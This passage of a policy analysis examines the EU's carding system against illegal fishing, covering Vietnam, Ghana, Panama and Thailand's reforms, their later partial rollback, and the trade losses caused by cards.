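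By then a sixth inspection was approaching, according to Lecourrier.vn's *Lutte contre la pêche INN* (2026). The measures meant to satisfy the Commission were still basic. Lecourrier.vn's *Pêche : intensifier les efforts* (2026) listed vessel registration, satellite monitoring and the tracing of landed fish. On 4 December the agriculture and environment ministry was still calling on coastal provinces to coordinate better and correct the shortcomings the Commission had found, according to Báo ảnh Việt Nam's *Key Tasks to Fully Address IUU Fishing Violations* (2026).

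Much of this coverage comes from state media, which are better evidence of the government's priorities than of conditions at sea. Hanoi wants the card lifted and has put senior people in charge, but it depends on provincial officials and a great many boat owners to carry out the orders. A threat to exports can persuade a cabinet fairly quickly, but it has less effect on a skipper who loses money by switching on a tracker. The mismatch that Kadfak, Marschke and Tong found between the new rules and the way people fish is one likely reason for the delay.

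Ghana's first card lasted from November 2013 to October 2015. The Commission issued a second in June 2021. Four years later Ghana replaced its 2002 fisheries act with a new one, the Fisheries and Aquaculture Act, 2025. Cobbinah (2026), in *Emelia Arthur*, describes the changes:

- The zone near the shore that is closed to industrial trawlers doubled in width, from six to 12 nautical miles.
- Penalties for IUU fishing went up.
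- The fisheries authority gained its own enforcement unit.

Ghana also began to publish fisheries data, which helped it gain admission in August 2026 to the Fisheries Transparency Initiative, an international scheme for openness about fishing.

Cobbinah is a deputy head of Ghana's Fisheries Commission and wrote the article in praise of his minister, Emelia Arthur, so his view of the results should be treated with some caution. But his dates suggest that the change of minister mattered at least as much as the second card. Arthur took office in January 2025, three and a half years after the card was issued. It had been in force for most of the previous government's term without producing the new law, though it may have given her a reason to act.

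Ghana's yellow card also remained in place. In July 2026 people in the country's fishing industry feared that it could turn red, according to B&FT's *Fisheries sector fears protracted validity of EU yellow card* (2026). In September Ghana was still asking the EU to clear it, according to the headline of *Ghana seeks EU clearance of yellow card over illegal fishing* (2026). On 1 December the Environmental Justice Foundation, a member of the coalition that studied the cards, wrote to congratulate the minister on her progress, but the detailed regulations needed under the 2025 act were still in draft, according to Ghanaian Times' *EJF congratulates Fisheries Minister on progress in fisheries governance* (2026).

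Panama's history is similar. The Commission warned it in the first batch in November 2012, lifted the card in October 2014 and issued another in December 2019. That second card was still open almost six years later. Both countries went a little over five years without a card before the Commission warned them again.

Only two of the 17 countries that had a card lifted later received another. More may have relapsed, because the count includes only declines that the Commission noticed and acted on. A second card can also mean that the Commission now expects more than it did the first time. Whether the two countries declined or the standard rose, their clearance in 2014 and 2015 is weak evidence of lasting reform.

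### Why the EU now lifts so few cards

The countries with recent cards may simply be harder cases. *Effects of the EU's Carding System for IUU Fishing* (2022), a study from Ewha Womans University in Seoul, used logit and probit models to estimate how the probability of having a card removed varied with other factors. It covered the 26 countries and territories that received cards up to 2020. Countries with more corruption and larger catches of wild fish were less likely to have a card removed. Both results are plausible, since bribes can make a good law ineffective and a large fleet takes more work to monitor.

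With only 26 countries, though, a few unusual cases can sway the result. Also, six of the ten cards in force at the end of 2020 dated from 2016 or later. If the countries that received cards later happened to be more corrupt, corruption could appear to delay removal when the real cause was that the Commission had become more cautious. The finding about catches also has major exceptions. Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines have big fishing industries and had their cards lifted, while tiny Saint Kitts and Nevis has had its card since 2014.

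Ghana and Panama are a better test of this explanation, because each country's first card can be compared with its second. Both cleared their first card in 23 months, and neither had cleared its second after more than four years. Corruption and the size of a fishing industry usually change slowly, so they are unlikely to explain the difference. Harder cases may explain part of the slowdown, but something about the process must have changed as well.

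The Commission may have become stricter. It once accepted rules and a credible plan, but now appears to want proof that the rules work in practice. When the Council delisted Belize in December 2014, the country had a new law and new rules, but its electronic catch reporting system and observer programme did not start until 2015. Guinea came off the list despite a poor record of reporting to ICCAT. Ghana now has a new law, a wider inshore zone and published data, and Vietnam has been through five inspections, yet both are still waiting for their warnings to be lifted.

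The relapses of Panama and Ghana gave them a good reason for this. But the relapses can't have started the slowdown, because Panama got its second card in December 2019, and by then Thailand and Taiwan had already waited more than three and a half years for clearance. Outsiders also can't compare the old demands with the new ones directly, because the Commission keeps its recommendations confidential. Ghana and Vietnam may just be performing worse at sea than Belize did.

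Another possibility is that the pressure has weakened. The regulation sets no deadline for a yellow card, but in the early years the Commission in effect set one by issuing red cards after a year or two. Once the Commission had gone more than five years without issuing a red card, a government could reasonably assume that a warning might last indefinitely. The European Court of Auditors concluded in Special Report 20/2022 that uneven checks and penalties among member states weakened the EU's controls on illegal fishing. If checks at some ports are lax, a warned country's exporters have less to worry about.

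Weaker pressure would explain the long silence over Saint Kitts and Nevis better than it explains Vietnam, whose government acts as if the threat is real. Vietnam is also evidence against the idea that governments no longer fear a red card, as is Ghana, whose fishing industry plainly fears one. The five countries still under red cards may fear them less, or may have found that they can manage without the European market. No country has left the list since 2016, so a government that expects to stay on it for years also has little reason to hurry.

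The most likely account combines two of these explanations. The Commission seems to have raised the standard for lifting a card while becoming less willing to replace a yellow card with a red one. Countries that try hard but fall short, as Vietnam apparently has, therefore keep their yellow cards, and so do countries that do very little. Seven of the ten cards issued since 2016 are still yellow.

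Vietnam's case fits poorly with a simple version of the market-access view. Its strong interest in keeping European buyers has kept illegal fishing on its leaders' agenda for nine years, but without a result that the Commission will accept. The guidance view allows for such delays, but years of inspections and recommendations haven't been enough either.

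## Thailand's reforms and their causes

In April 2015 the Commission gave Thailand a yellow card, the same kind of warning Vietnam received, and lifted it after 45 months. In that time the government rewrote its fisheries law, put satellite trackers on its larger fishing vessels and began to inspect them as they left and entered port. But the United States, journalists and seafood buyers were also pressing Thailand, mostly about forced labour on fishing boats, so the reforms can't all be attributed to the card. Parliament has since loosened parts of the law, which is some further evidence about why the government passed it.

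### The talks and the warning

Thailand exports a lot of fish that it didn't catch. Its canneries and other processors depend heavily on imports. In a June 2025 presentation, Thailand's Department of Fisheries put these at 2.14 million tonnes, compared with 2.53 million tonnes that the country caught or farmed itself. An exporter with so many suppliers needs good records to show that the fish in a particular tin of tuna was caught legally, and Thailand didn't have such records in the early 2010s.

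Officials from DG MARE, the Commission's fisheries department, visited Thailand in 2011, 2012 and October 2014. Naiki and Rakpong describe a lively exchange of comments, rebuttals and reports during and after each visit. The European officials objected that Thailand had no national system for tracking its vessels outside Thai waters and could not continuously monitor foreign vessels inside them. The main fisheries law dated from 1947 and did not allow adequate penalties. Thailand also had no national plan against illegal fishing.

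It was also unclear who was in charge. *More than just a carding system* (Kadfak and Linke, 2021) explains that two different kinds of local authority managed small-scale and large-scale fishing and reported to different ministries. The Marine Department, then part of the transport ministry, was supposed to inspect and register seafarers but did not.

After the 2014 visit, Thai officials expected a yellow card and hurried to replace the 1947 law. The new Fisheries Act appeared in the Royal Gazette on 28 April 2015, a week after the Commission issued the card. Naiki and Rakpong are inconsistent about what the Act achieved, saying in one place that it responded to most of the EU's comments and in another that it addressed none of them directly. But they clearly say that the government launched it too early and that it left many of Thailand's international obligations unmet.

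The Commission's published reasons for the card largely repeated what its officials had said on their visits. Thailand checked landings poorly, kept inadequate logbooks, didn't track its vessels and couldn't reliably trace its fish. Its law was out of date, and its enforcement was too weak to deter illegal fishing. The Commission also noted that Thailand had joined few fisheries agreements.

Prime Minister Prayut Chan-o-cha, whose government had come to power in a military coup in 2014, responded within about a week by ordering action against illegal fishing. The main reform, the *Royal Ordinance on Fisheries B.E. 2558 (2015)*, followed in November. A royal ordinance is a law that the cabinet can issue in an emergency before parliament has debated it. This one repealed a Fisheries Act published less than seven months earlier. The government revised the ordinance in 2017 and supplemented it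 with about 100 ministerial decrees and announcements.

### Tracking, inspections and fines

The new controls cover the whole trip of any commercial vessel of 30 gross tonnes or more. Before the vessel leaves one of the country's 32 busiest ports, inspectors check it, including its registration, fishing gear and crew. At sea, a satellite device reports its position to a monitoring centre with more than 80 full-time officers and 120 other staff. The owner must keep a logbook and report the data regularly. If the vessel fishes outside Thai waters, it must carry an observer, although the first 42 observers did not board tuna vessels until 2018. When it returns, inspectors check the catch and crew.

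An electronic traceability system then holds records of the fish from the logbook to the market, including purchase documents and records of transfers between vessels. Officials can compare these records with data from 1,063 fishing ports around the world. The system addressed the EU's complaint that Thai producers could not show where their raw material came from. Thailand also set up a Command Centre for Combating Illegal Fishing in 2015, which collected information from all the agencies involved, trained staff and dealt directly with the EU.

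Small-scale fishers do not have to carry trackers. The original ordinance required them to stay within three nautical miles of the coast and commercial vessels to stay outside that zone. In June 2025 the department counted 46,477 small-scale vessels and 9,689 commercial ones, so the tracking rule leaves out more than four-fifths of Thailand's boats, though the commercial vessels are much larger.

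The penalties set by law rose sharply. For the most serious offences, owners faced fines of 20 to 30 million baht, roughly half to three-quarters of a million euros, and the fine could rise to five times the value of the catch if that was more. A special section of the criminal court dealt with fisheries cases. Naiki and Rakpong report 4,448 cases between 2015 and July 2018, with total fines of over 400 million baht. They present these as serious cases, but the average fine was only about 90,000 baht, or roughly €2,400. The authorities used the law thousands of times, but most of the cases must have involved much smaller penalties than the ones that alarmed vessel owners.

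European officials demanded this system and also helped to design it. They recommended ports as the best place for a full check of a vessel, its catch and its crew. During visits, they also suggested how to store the documents, and Thailand moved them to an online database to prevent forgery. The European Parliament's fisheries committee visited in November 2016, and DG MARE returned in April 2018.

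The Commission also gave Thailand more time by extending an early deadline. EU Reporter quoted Linnea Engstrom, a Swedish Green member of the European Parliament, who thought the original timetable had been impossible because Thailand was starting "almost from scratch" on vessel tracking. The same report included another comment in favour of keeping the threat of a red card, as long as the threat was real. The extension suggests that the Commission cared more about getting the system built than about punishing delay.

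Thai representatives received a generally favourable response when they visited the European Parliament in November 2018, and the Commission lifted the card in January 2019. It said that Thailand had brought its law into line with international agreements, introduced deterrent penalties, and improved its monitoring and port inspections. It concluded that the Thai authorities had "all the necessary policies in place". The Commission was assessing laws and systems, and it gave no estimate of how much illegal fishing had fallen.

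### How forced labour entered the talks

Thai fishing boats relied on migrant workers, mostly from Myanmar and Cambodia. As fish became scarcer near the coast, boats had to travel further, and owners saved money by hiring cheap crews through brokers. In a 2013 survey by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, more than 40% of the workers reported deductions from their wages for recruitment and living costs. Only 14% had access to a passport or certificate of identity. Workers who had no papers and owed money to a broker had almost no way to leave a boat far out at sea. Kadfak and Linke also cite evidence of debt bondage, withheld wages, violence and murder.

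In 2014 and 2015, journalists and campaigners exposed these conditions as "modern slavery", and the EU came under pressure to respond. The Commission's formal decision on Thailand left labour out because the IUU Regulation doesn't cover working conditions. But DG MARE had raised the issue in its comments and recommendations, and members of the European Parliament raised it again when they visited.

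Kadfak and Linke traced what happened next through documents, fieldwork and interviews with 46 people, including EU and Thai officials, boat owners, campaigners and staff of UN agencies. They found that the talks included labour from the beginning and later split into a Fishery Dialogue on catches and controls and a Labour Dialogue on the treatment of workers. The ILO and the International Organization for Migration, the UN's migration agency, were also involved. Because most interviewees had taken part in the reform or watched it closely, the study is better evidence on how labour entered the talks than on how crews lived afterwards.

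Measures against illegal fishing and forced labour overlapped in practice. An inspector who counts a crew at departure can see whether anyone is missing on return, and a tracked vessel can't easily stay out of sight for months. The ordinance is meant to prevent forced labour and protect seafarers' welfare as well as stop illegal fishing, according to the summary in Ecolex, a database of environmental law. Owners could be fined about €20,000 for each illegal worker on board.

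In 2019 Thailand became the first Asian country to ratify the ILO's convention on work in fishing, and it passed a separate act to apply it. Naiki and Rakpong point out that the act did not fully cover the convention's rules on sleeping quarters, sanitation and social security, and that foreign workers could not fully use the remedies in Thai labour law.

The Commission praised Thailand's efforts on trafficking and working conditions when it lifted the card. Naiki and Rakpong think these efforts clearly helped get the card lifted. If so, the EU used a warning about one problem to get action on another. Many people will be glad of that, but it also meant that Thailand could not tell from the regulation alone what it had to do.

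### How much the card explains

The EU bought only a small share of Thailand's fishery exports, which weakens the simplest explanation for the reform, that Thailand feared losing those sales. In 2019 and 2020 the EU took about 6% of the exports by value and was their fourth-largest destination. The share was presumably higher before the card, since Naiki and Rakpong say that exports to the EU fell immediately after it. But even in 2024, five years after the card was lifted, the share was only about 8%. This rough estimate divides the 14.03 billion baht of EU sales reported in The Nation's *Fisheries Department issues hygiene standards for vessels exporting seafood to the EU* (2025) by the total of 174.9 billion baht in SeafoodSource's *Thai Parliament passes controversial amendments to Fisheries Law*. The two figures may not cover exactly the same products.

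A red card would legally have blocked only part of this trade, because it would not have covered farmed shrimp or the tuna that Thai canneries buy from other countries' fleets. The threat was quite small for an industry of this size if judged only by the imports that customs officers would have had to refuse.

Buyers may not have drawn these distinctions. Naiki and Rakpong report that the whole range of Thai seafood exports to the EU suffered after the yellow card, although the card did not legally block any imports. They also mention a shrimp disease and the loss of EU tariff preferences, so the card is unlikely to account for the entire decline. More than half of Thailand's seafood exports in 2024 went to markets with strict sustainability and labour standards, including the United States, Japan and Australia as well as the EU. If a European ban had led buyers in the other markets to doubt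 Thai seafood, Thailand could have lost far more than its European sales.

Naiki and Rakpong say that the government considered European market access economically essential, but also wanted to improve its image at home and abroad after the coup. This fits the emphasis on reputation in the environmental groups' interviews with Thai officials.

#### The American rating and the press

In 2014, a year before the yellow card, the United States lowered Thailand to Tier 3, the worst grade in its annual report on human trafficking. The Bangkok Post's *Fishing change risks new yellow card* presents the 2015 ordinance as a response to both the downgrade and the EU's threat. The downgrade is a good explanation for the labour rules but a poor one for the rules on logbooks, fish traceability and observers on tuna boats, which closely match what DG MARE had been asking for since 2011.

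The dates also suggest that the card had an effect of its own. The United States raised Thailand's rating in 2016, to the Tier 2 Watchlist according to SeafoodSource's *EJF cautions that proposed rollback of Thai fisheries reforms*, but the EU kept its card in place for more than two years after that. If the American rating had been the main reason for the fisheries measures, the work should have slowed once the rating improved. Instead, Thailand revised the ordinance in 2017 and put its first observers on tuna vessels in 2018. This isn't conclusive, because Thailand could have been downgraded again, and its rating has moved between Tier 2 and the Watchlist since. A government may also finish a reform simply because it has started.

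The effect of press coverage is harder to separate from that of the card. Kadfak and Linke think international criticism of the industry influenced the Commission's decision to issue the card. The same criticism gave Thailand and its seafood companies a reason to act, whatever the Commission did. Some of the reform that seems to result from the card could therefore have resulted from the coverage. This is a serious problem for any estimate of the card's effect on labour. It is less serious for fisheries controls, because DG MARE had begun its visits before the coverage of 2014 and 2015.

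#### A government that could rule by decree

The military government could act faster than an elected one because it did not have to get the ordinance through a parliament where vessel owners had allies. Naiki and Rakpong doubt that an elected government would have moved as quickly. Critics in Thailand faulted the military government for using fast-track laws to avoid scrutiny.

But military rule was not necessary for reform under a yellow card. South Korea and the Philippines both had elected governments, and the Commission cleared them much faster than Thailand, though they may have had less to fix. The coup probably explains the speed and severity of the Thai law, and the lack of consultation that Kadfak and colleagues criticise. It also makes the Commission's visits harder to compare over time. Those in 2011 and 2012 led to no new fisheries law and the one in October 2014 did, but by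 then Thailand had both a new government and the worst American rating.

#### What Thailand might have done without a card

The short-lived Fisheries Act of April 2015 is the best available guide to what Thailand would have done without the card, because the government prepared it before the card arrived. It replaced the 1947 law and provided for vessel tracking, so some modernisation was already on the way. The heavy penalties, port inspections and most of the detailed rules came later. Even so, the act probably went further than Thailand would have gone without EU pressure, since officials wrote it after three EU visits and were expecting a warning.

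Without EU pressure, Thailand would probably still have passed some protections for fishing crews, because the American rating and press coverage gave it good reason to. It might also have introduced some tracking to enforce them. It would have been much less likely to build an electronic system for tracing fish or place observers on distant vessels by 2018. The evidence that the EU caused these fisheries controls is fairly strong. It rests on the timing of Thailand's measures and how closely they matched the EU's demands.

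The Thai case is weaker evidence on whether the formal card was necessary or talks alone would eventually have been enough. Officials rushed the first law because they expected a card, which suggests that the threat mattered, but after 2015 the threat and the advice came together, so their effects are hard to separate. The case also doesn't show that expertise and monitoring would have worked on a government with nothing to lose.

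### Results at sea and on board

Labour minister Julapun Amornvivat told the EU's ambassador in August 2026 that, by the government's own figures, the number of fishing vessels found breaking the law had fallen from 544 in fiscal year 2018 to seven in fiscal year 2026. According to the Thai news outlet VoiceTV (2026), which carried the ministry's account, inspectors worked in 21 coastal provinces with interpreters for English, Burmese and Khmer. The minister said the authorities prosecuted every case.

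Some of that fall is probably real. Owners have had years to learn the rules, and the threat of prosecution gives them a reason to comply. But the figure counts violations that inspectors found, so it also falls if they look less carefully. Kadfak and colleagues observed that inspections had mostly become document checks after the EU lifted the card. The minister also spoke almost two months before the fiscal year ended. Without knowing how many vessels the teams inspected each year, and how thoroughly, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from owners breaking fewer rules.

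Most of the migrant crew members whom Kadfak and colleagues interviewed reported better conditions, which gives the claim of progress some support. But conditions could improve for ordinary workers even if inspectors still missed the worst cases. Foreign workers held just over half of the 95,198 jobs on commercial vessels in the fisheries department's 2025 count, so the gaps in their legal protection still matter.

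There is less evidence about fish stocks. In July 2026 the cabinet approved a fisheries plan for 2023 to 2027, more than halfway through that period. A government spokeswoman quoted in RYT9's *ครม.ไฟเขียวแผนประมง 5 ปี ฟื้นทรัพยากรสัตว์น้ำ แก้ปัญหาประมงผิดกม* listed declining marine resources and illegal fishing among the problems the industry still faced. Seven years after the Commission lifted the card, then, the government was not claiming to have solved either problem. This doesn't show that the reform failed, because stocks can take years to recover and are also harmed by climate change, which the spokeswoman mentioned too.

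Thailand's basic controls on fishing remain in place. Its compliance report to IOTC (2026), the regional body for Indian Ocean tuna, lists vessel tracking, electronic monitoring, observers and a system of sanctions. But the report is Thailand's own account, and it could list rules that officials no longer apply strictly.

### Parliament loosens the law

Commercial vessel owners never accepted the ordinance. The National Fisheries Association of Thailand, which represents the larger operators, argued that it had made fishing unprofitable and that its penalties were too harsh and ineffective. Once Thailand had an elected parliament again, politicians across the parties supported these complaints. In February 2024 the House of Representatives unanimously approved eight draft amendments at their first reading.

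The early proposals would have abolished prison terms for all IUU offences and cut some fines by 98%, according to an article republished by ICSF, an organisation that supports fishworkers. The maximum fine for fishing in a marine protected area, for example, would have dropped from about US$825,000 to US$13,750. They would also have let vessels transfer fish at sea again, which makes it easier to mix legal and illegal catches before anyone inspects them.

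In June 2024, while parliament was still considering the legislation, the European Commission told its seafood advisers in *Reply to MAC Advise on Thailand FTA* (2024) that it shared their concerns about a "potential rollback" of nine years of progress and was watching the legislation closely. In Thailand, the head of a special committee on the subject said some senators had heard that the EU was following the changes. He thought another warning was possible if the amendments went too far, especially on destructive gear and workers' welfare.

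Parliament then took more than a year to agree. The House approved the bill in December 2024. The Senate accepted 70 of the bill's sections but rejected the one that would have allowed fishing at night with lights and fine-mesh nets. SeafoodSource's *Bill that would roll back Thailand’s fisheries reforms stalls in parliament* attributes the delay to steady opposition. A joint committee worked out a compromise, and both houses passed it in September 2025.

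The final version was milder than the first drafts. The Maritime Executive's *Thailand's legal reforms could bring back bad old days for fishing* reports that 15 of the 18 proposals that worried the Environmental Justice Foundation had been amended. The foundation still objected to transfers at sea, lighter penalties for illegal fishing and the removal of labour protections in seafood processing. The government said the last change would remove overlapping rules. Bancha Sukkaew, then head of the fisheries department, said the new law would raise fishers' incomes and support sustainable fishing. The law also expanded the rights of small-scale fishers, according to The Thaiger's *Parliament passes Fisheries Act amendment; concerns over marine conservation*.

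The government had already weakened vessel tracking by regulation. From 29 August 2025, support and transport vessels no longer had to carry trackers. Together with the return of transfers at sea, this could matter more than the lower fines, because a tracked trawler might hand its catch to an untracked carrier. The record that the EU spent years helping Thailand build would then have a gap between the trawler and the port.

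#### The fight over night fishing

The most bitter argument has been over section 69 of the ordinance. It banned fishing at night with surrounding nets whose mesh is smaller than 2.5 centimetres, because they can catch young fish along with the anchovies that crews want. The amended section lets the agriculture minister allow these nets beyond 12 nautical miles from shore, in designated areas and subject to public hearings and research reviews every two years. The senators' objections in February 2025 concerned the same section (Wipatayotin, 2025, *Fisheries Act revised amid objections*).

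Small-scale fishers led the opposition. Piya Tetyam, the chairman of their federation, said that about 175 commercial vessels would benefit while small boats that depend on mature fish would suffer. He pointed out that the practice had been illegal since 1983, before the EU made its demands. The dispute also complicates the coercion view. The EU's demands burdened commercial owners heavily, but some poorer fishers now defend some of the resulting rules.

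The amendments were law by July 2026, when The Active's *ประมงพื้นบ้าน บุก อว. จี้ รองนายกฯ “ ยศชนัน ” หยุดลักไก่ ม. 69* (2026) described the ordinance as amended in 2025. More than 80 small-scale fishers protested in person to Deputy Prime Minister Yodchanan Wongsawat, who chairs the national fisheries policy committee, about how officials were applying section 69 and the rule on catching young fish. He halted a draft plan for research into night fishing.

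On 3 and 4 October, after the halt, more than 25 officials, academics, conservationists and fishers took part in a preliminary test of the nets in Rayong province. In a press release carried by the Thai news site newswit (2026), the fisheries department said that it was only collecting information and had not given permission for this kind of fishing. The most controversial part of the new law was still not in use in the autumn of 2026.

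In June 2026 another deputy prime minister, Phiphat Ratchakitprakarn, told the Marine Department to move faster in relaxing six sets of vessel rules, according to Thairath Online's *Phiphat Accelerates Unlocking of 6 Fisheries Laws to Reduce Costs* (2026). One change would allow the construction of new vessels. Supporters of the 2025 amendments had argued that a bar on new large trawlers would prevent overfishing, and the change would undercut that argument if it covered such trawlers.

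#### What still restrains the government

Thailand had no card in November 2025, two months after parliament passed the amendments. In the labour ministry's friendly account of the meeting with the EU ambassador in August 2026, the minister thanked the EU for supporting a regional project on fishworkers' rights and Thailand's bid to join the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy market economies. He described the lifting of the card in 2019 as a starting point rather than the end of the work. The account mentions no complaint about the new law, though a ministry would have little reason to publicise one.

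The EU now has a second source of influence because Thailand wants a trade agreement. The two sides resumed negotiations in 2023 but had not reached a final deal by September 2026, according to Thailand Business News' *Thailand Says No Final Agreement Reached in EU FTA Talks* (2026). Tuna became a priority for Thailand after the United States imposed new tariffs. The European fishing industry wants tuna left out of the agreement, or at least subject to strict rules of origin, and says duty-free Thai imports would threaten 25,000 European jobs.

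European politicians have also connected the trade talks to Thailand's fisheries law. In *Proposal for a reform of fisheries legislation in Thailand*, a question to the Commission, Member of the European Parliament Millán Mon (2023) raised both subjects and quoted a resolution about the threat to Europe's canning industry. This gives Thai critics some reason to suspect protectionism, though a concern about illegal fishing can be sincere even if it helps a competitor.

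The amendments are also evidence of why Thailand made the original reform. If Thai leaders had fully adopted the EU's aims, as the guidance view suggests, parliament would have had less reason to reduce penalties and relax tracking after the EU lifted the card. Its members seem to have regarded much of the ordinance as a burden they accepted to satisfy foreigners. But they gave up many of their original proposals while senators worried about another card and small-scale fishers campaigned against the bill. The possibility of a new warning probably helped limit how far they weakened the law, even though the EU had not issued one.

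## How much trade the cards cost

A yellow card reduces a country's fish exports to the EU by about a quarter on average, and a red card by more than four-fifths. These are heavy losses for a country that sells most of its fish to Europe. But Thailand, which carried out one of the most extensive reforms, stood to lose only a few percent of its seafood exports. Lost sales therefore can't fully explain how the warned governments responded, though they help explain which ones acted. Of the countries the Commission had warned by October 2015, all those allowed to sell fish to the EU eventually got their cards lifted, compared with fewer than half of the others.

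### The average loss

Kim and Lim (2024), in *Economic impacts of the European Union carding system on global fish trade*, estimated these averages with structural gravity models. A gravity model predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the cost of trading between them, which depends on factors such as distance and tariffs. A structural model also accounts for each country's other trading options. For example, an exporter will sell less to Spain if Japan pays more. Researchers can then estimate how far a carded country's sales to the EU fell below what the model predicts without the card.

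Exports fell by 23% under a yellow card and 83% under a red one. Kim and Lim also expressed these effects as tariffs, equating a yellow card with a 5% tariff and a red card with a 43% tariff. These figures are consistent with a 1% rise in price cutting sales by about 5%. At that rate, a 5% tariff reduces trade by about 22% and a 43% tariff by 83%. Sales this sensitive to price suggest that European importers can easily buy similar fish from another country.

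The red-card figure probably rests on very few countries. *The Impact of the EU IUU Regulation on Seafood Trade Flows* (Mundy, 2018) lists the 23 countries and territories that had received cards by the end of 2016. Only 13 of them were allowed to export seafood to the EU at any time from 2005 to 2016, and only three of those ever received a red card: Belize, Guinea and Sri Lanka.

Other changes in trade policy can also be mistaken for the effect of a card. Thailand lost its EU tariff preferences in January 2015, less than four months before its yellow card. According to the World Bank's *A Trade-Based Analysis of the Economic Impact of Non-Compliance* (2021), a study of Vietnam's seafood trade, the EU tariff on frozen shrimp was 12% for Thailand but 4.2% for Indonesia and India, which still had preferences. That 7.8-point gap is larger than the tariff equivalent of a yellow card.

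### Why a warning cuts trade and a ban doesn't end it

A yellow card does not legally restrict trade, but it can make a country's fish harder to import. Spain, for example, checked Ghanaian tuna more closely during Ghana's first yellow card. In one two-year period, Spanish authorities sent 1,643 requests to other countries to verify certificates and refused 58 consignments, more than any other member state reported. These requests delay shipments, so an importer may prefer a supplier from a country without a card. Mundy notes that European companies had begun to use the cards to judge the risk of buying from a country.

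Exports can rise temporarily after a warning, as traders hurry to sell before a possible ban. France bought 375 tonnes of fresh and chilled fish from Sri Lanka in the two years before the country's yellow card and 1,096 tonnes in the two years after. Spain's imports of frozen fish from Belize rose by 12% in the year after Belize was warned. Lower prices may have attracted some of these buyers, since a card makes the fish less appealing to others.

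After Sri Lanka's red card, EU seafood imports from the country fell by 82%, from an average of 6,340 tonnes a year between 2011 and 2014 to 1,150 tonnes in 2015. Some trade continued because the EU had delayed the ban by three months, until mid-January 2015, so that traders could complete existing contracts. Once the ban began, it also continued because Sri Lankan companies could still export fish that foreign vessels had landed in the country's ports.

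Some Sri Lankan vessels also switched to the Maldivian flag. The Czech Republic and the Netherlands then reported receiving more catch certificates from the Maldives. An owner who changes flags can keep selling to Europe, but the country that lost the vessel still has a reason to reform.

Sri Lanka's sales to the EU had already fallen before 2015. They averaged 12,530 tonnes a year from 2007 to 2010, about twice the later figure. The EU suspended the country's tariff preferences in August 2010 because of human rights violations, and this may have caused much of the earlier decline. Comparing 2015 with those years would therefore overstate the red card's effect.

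### What the averages mean for different exporters

A country that sends 6% of its seafood exports to the EU, as Thailand did in 2019 and 2020, has little to lose. If those sales fall by 23%, it loses about 1.4% of its total seafood exports, and if they fall by 83%, it loses 5%. This assumes that it can't sell any of the fish elsewhere.

The same calculation gives very different results for countries that depend on the European market. From 2010 to 2014, Ghana sent 82% of its fish exports to the EU and Senegal sent 77% (Sumaila 2019, *A Carding System as an Approach to Increasing the Economic Risk*).

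| Country | EU share of seafood exports | Loss under a yellow card | Loss under a red card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand (2019–2020) | 6% | 1.4% | 5% |
| Vietnam (2017) | 18% | 4% | 15% |
| Senegal (2010–2014) | 77% | 18% | 64% |
| Ghana (2010–2014) | 82% | 19% | 68% |

*Losses are percentages of the country's total seafood exports, before any trade diversion.*

These figures are illustrations based on an average, not forecasts. The red-card figure is probably much too high for Vietnam, because more than two-thirds of its seafood sales to the EU in 2019 came from fish and shrimp farms, which a ban would mostly not affect.

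Thailand's share was higher when it received its card. Its exports of canned and processed seafood to the EU fell from $346 million in 2015, about 9% of its worldwide exports of these products, to $221 million in 2018. The drop equaled about 3% of the 2015 worldwide total. Sales to the rest of the world also fell slightly, so Thai companies did not make up the loss in other markets.

Mundy found that the value of EU seafood imports from Thailand fell from a peak of €689 million in 2011 to €368 million by 2016. The card can't account for all of this drop, because imports peaked four years before the warning. European authorities had also rejected many consignments of Thai canned tuna on health grounds in 2012.

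### Diversion inside and outside Europe

A card is less of a threat to a country that can easily sell its fish to someone else. Mundy, working for a coalition of environmental groups, looked for such trade diversion in the monthly imports of the 28 countries then in the EU. Mundy compared imports in the 12 and 24 months before and after each card, and investigated changes of at least 20% where a member state imported more than 100 tonnes a year.

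Much of the trade in tuna and swordfish shifted from one EU importer to another. When Spain's imports of swordfish from carded countries fell, Portugal's rose, and Portugal then sold more to Spain. In the year after Thailand's yellow card, imports of Thai processed tuna fell by about 40% in Germany and 20% in Spain but rose by about 25% in the Netherlands, which sold more tuna to both countries.

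Uneven checks probably explain some of these shifts. Italy's imports from eight of the 13 carded countries that could export to the EU jumped around the time of the yellow card. Yet in one two-year period, Italy asked other countries to verify only two of the roughly 57,000 certificates it received. Some of the fish that moved between ports may have been legal, and the data don't show why individual importers changed routes. But the same patterns appeared after cards issued in different years, which makes coincidence less likely.

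This kind of diversion doesn't reduce a country's total sales to the EU. It may be one reason the average loss under a yellow card isn't higher than 23%.

Some trade may have left Europe altogether. EU imports of squid, octopus and cuttlefish from South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand declined after the regulation took effect in 2010. Mundy suggests that exporters may have found less demanding buyers elsewhere, but European import data can't confirm this. Not every country has that option, because some seafood industries developed to supply Europe and may struggle to compete in other markets.

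#### Vietnam's sales to other markets

Between 2017, when Vietnam received its yellow card, and 2019, its exports of wild-caught seafood to the EU fell by $43 million, or 10%, while those to the United States rose by $118 million and those to Japan by $211 million. These figures come from the World Bank study, which two officials of VASEP, the Vietnamese seafood exporters' association, prepared with an academic.

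Vietnam seems to have mostly benefited from growing demand elsewhere instead of redirecting the seafood Europe no longer bought. Squid and octopus accounted for about $39 million of the lost European sales, but Vietnam sold only $5 million more of them to the United States and $8 million less to Japan. Most of the American growth was in tuna, and Europe was still buying nearly as much Vietnamese tuna as before. Some squid may have gone to South Korea or China, where Vietnam's sales of wild-caught seafood also grew.

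Vietnam's exports of farmed seafood, which needs no catch certificate, fell by 13% over those two years, slightly more than its exports of wild-caught seafood. Much of the decline probably had causes other than the card, though the card may have damaged the reputation of all Vietnamese seafood.

The study estimates that a red card would cost Vietnam $480 million a year. Of this, $387 million is roughly what the EU paid for Vietnam's wild-caught seafood in 2019, and the study assumes a ban would stop all of that trade. The other $93 million is an assumed 10% loss on farmed shrimp and pangasius, a catfish, to account for a worse reputation, more customs checks and missed tariff cuts under Vietnam's trade agreement with the EU.

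The wild-caught part of the estimate is an upper limit, because the authors did not subtract what exporters could sell instead to other countries or at home. Even the full $480 million is less than 6% of Vietnam's 2019 seafood exports of $8.6 billion.

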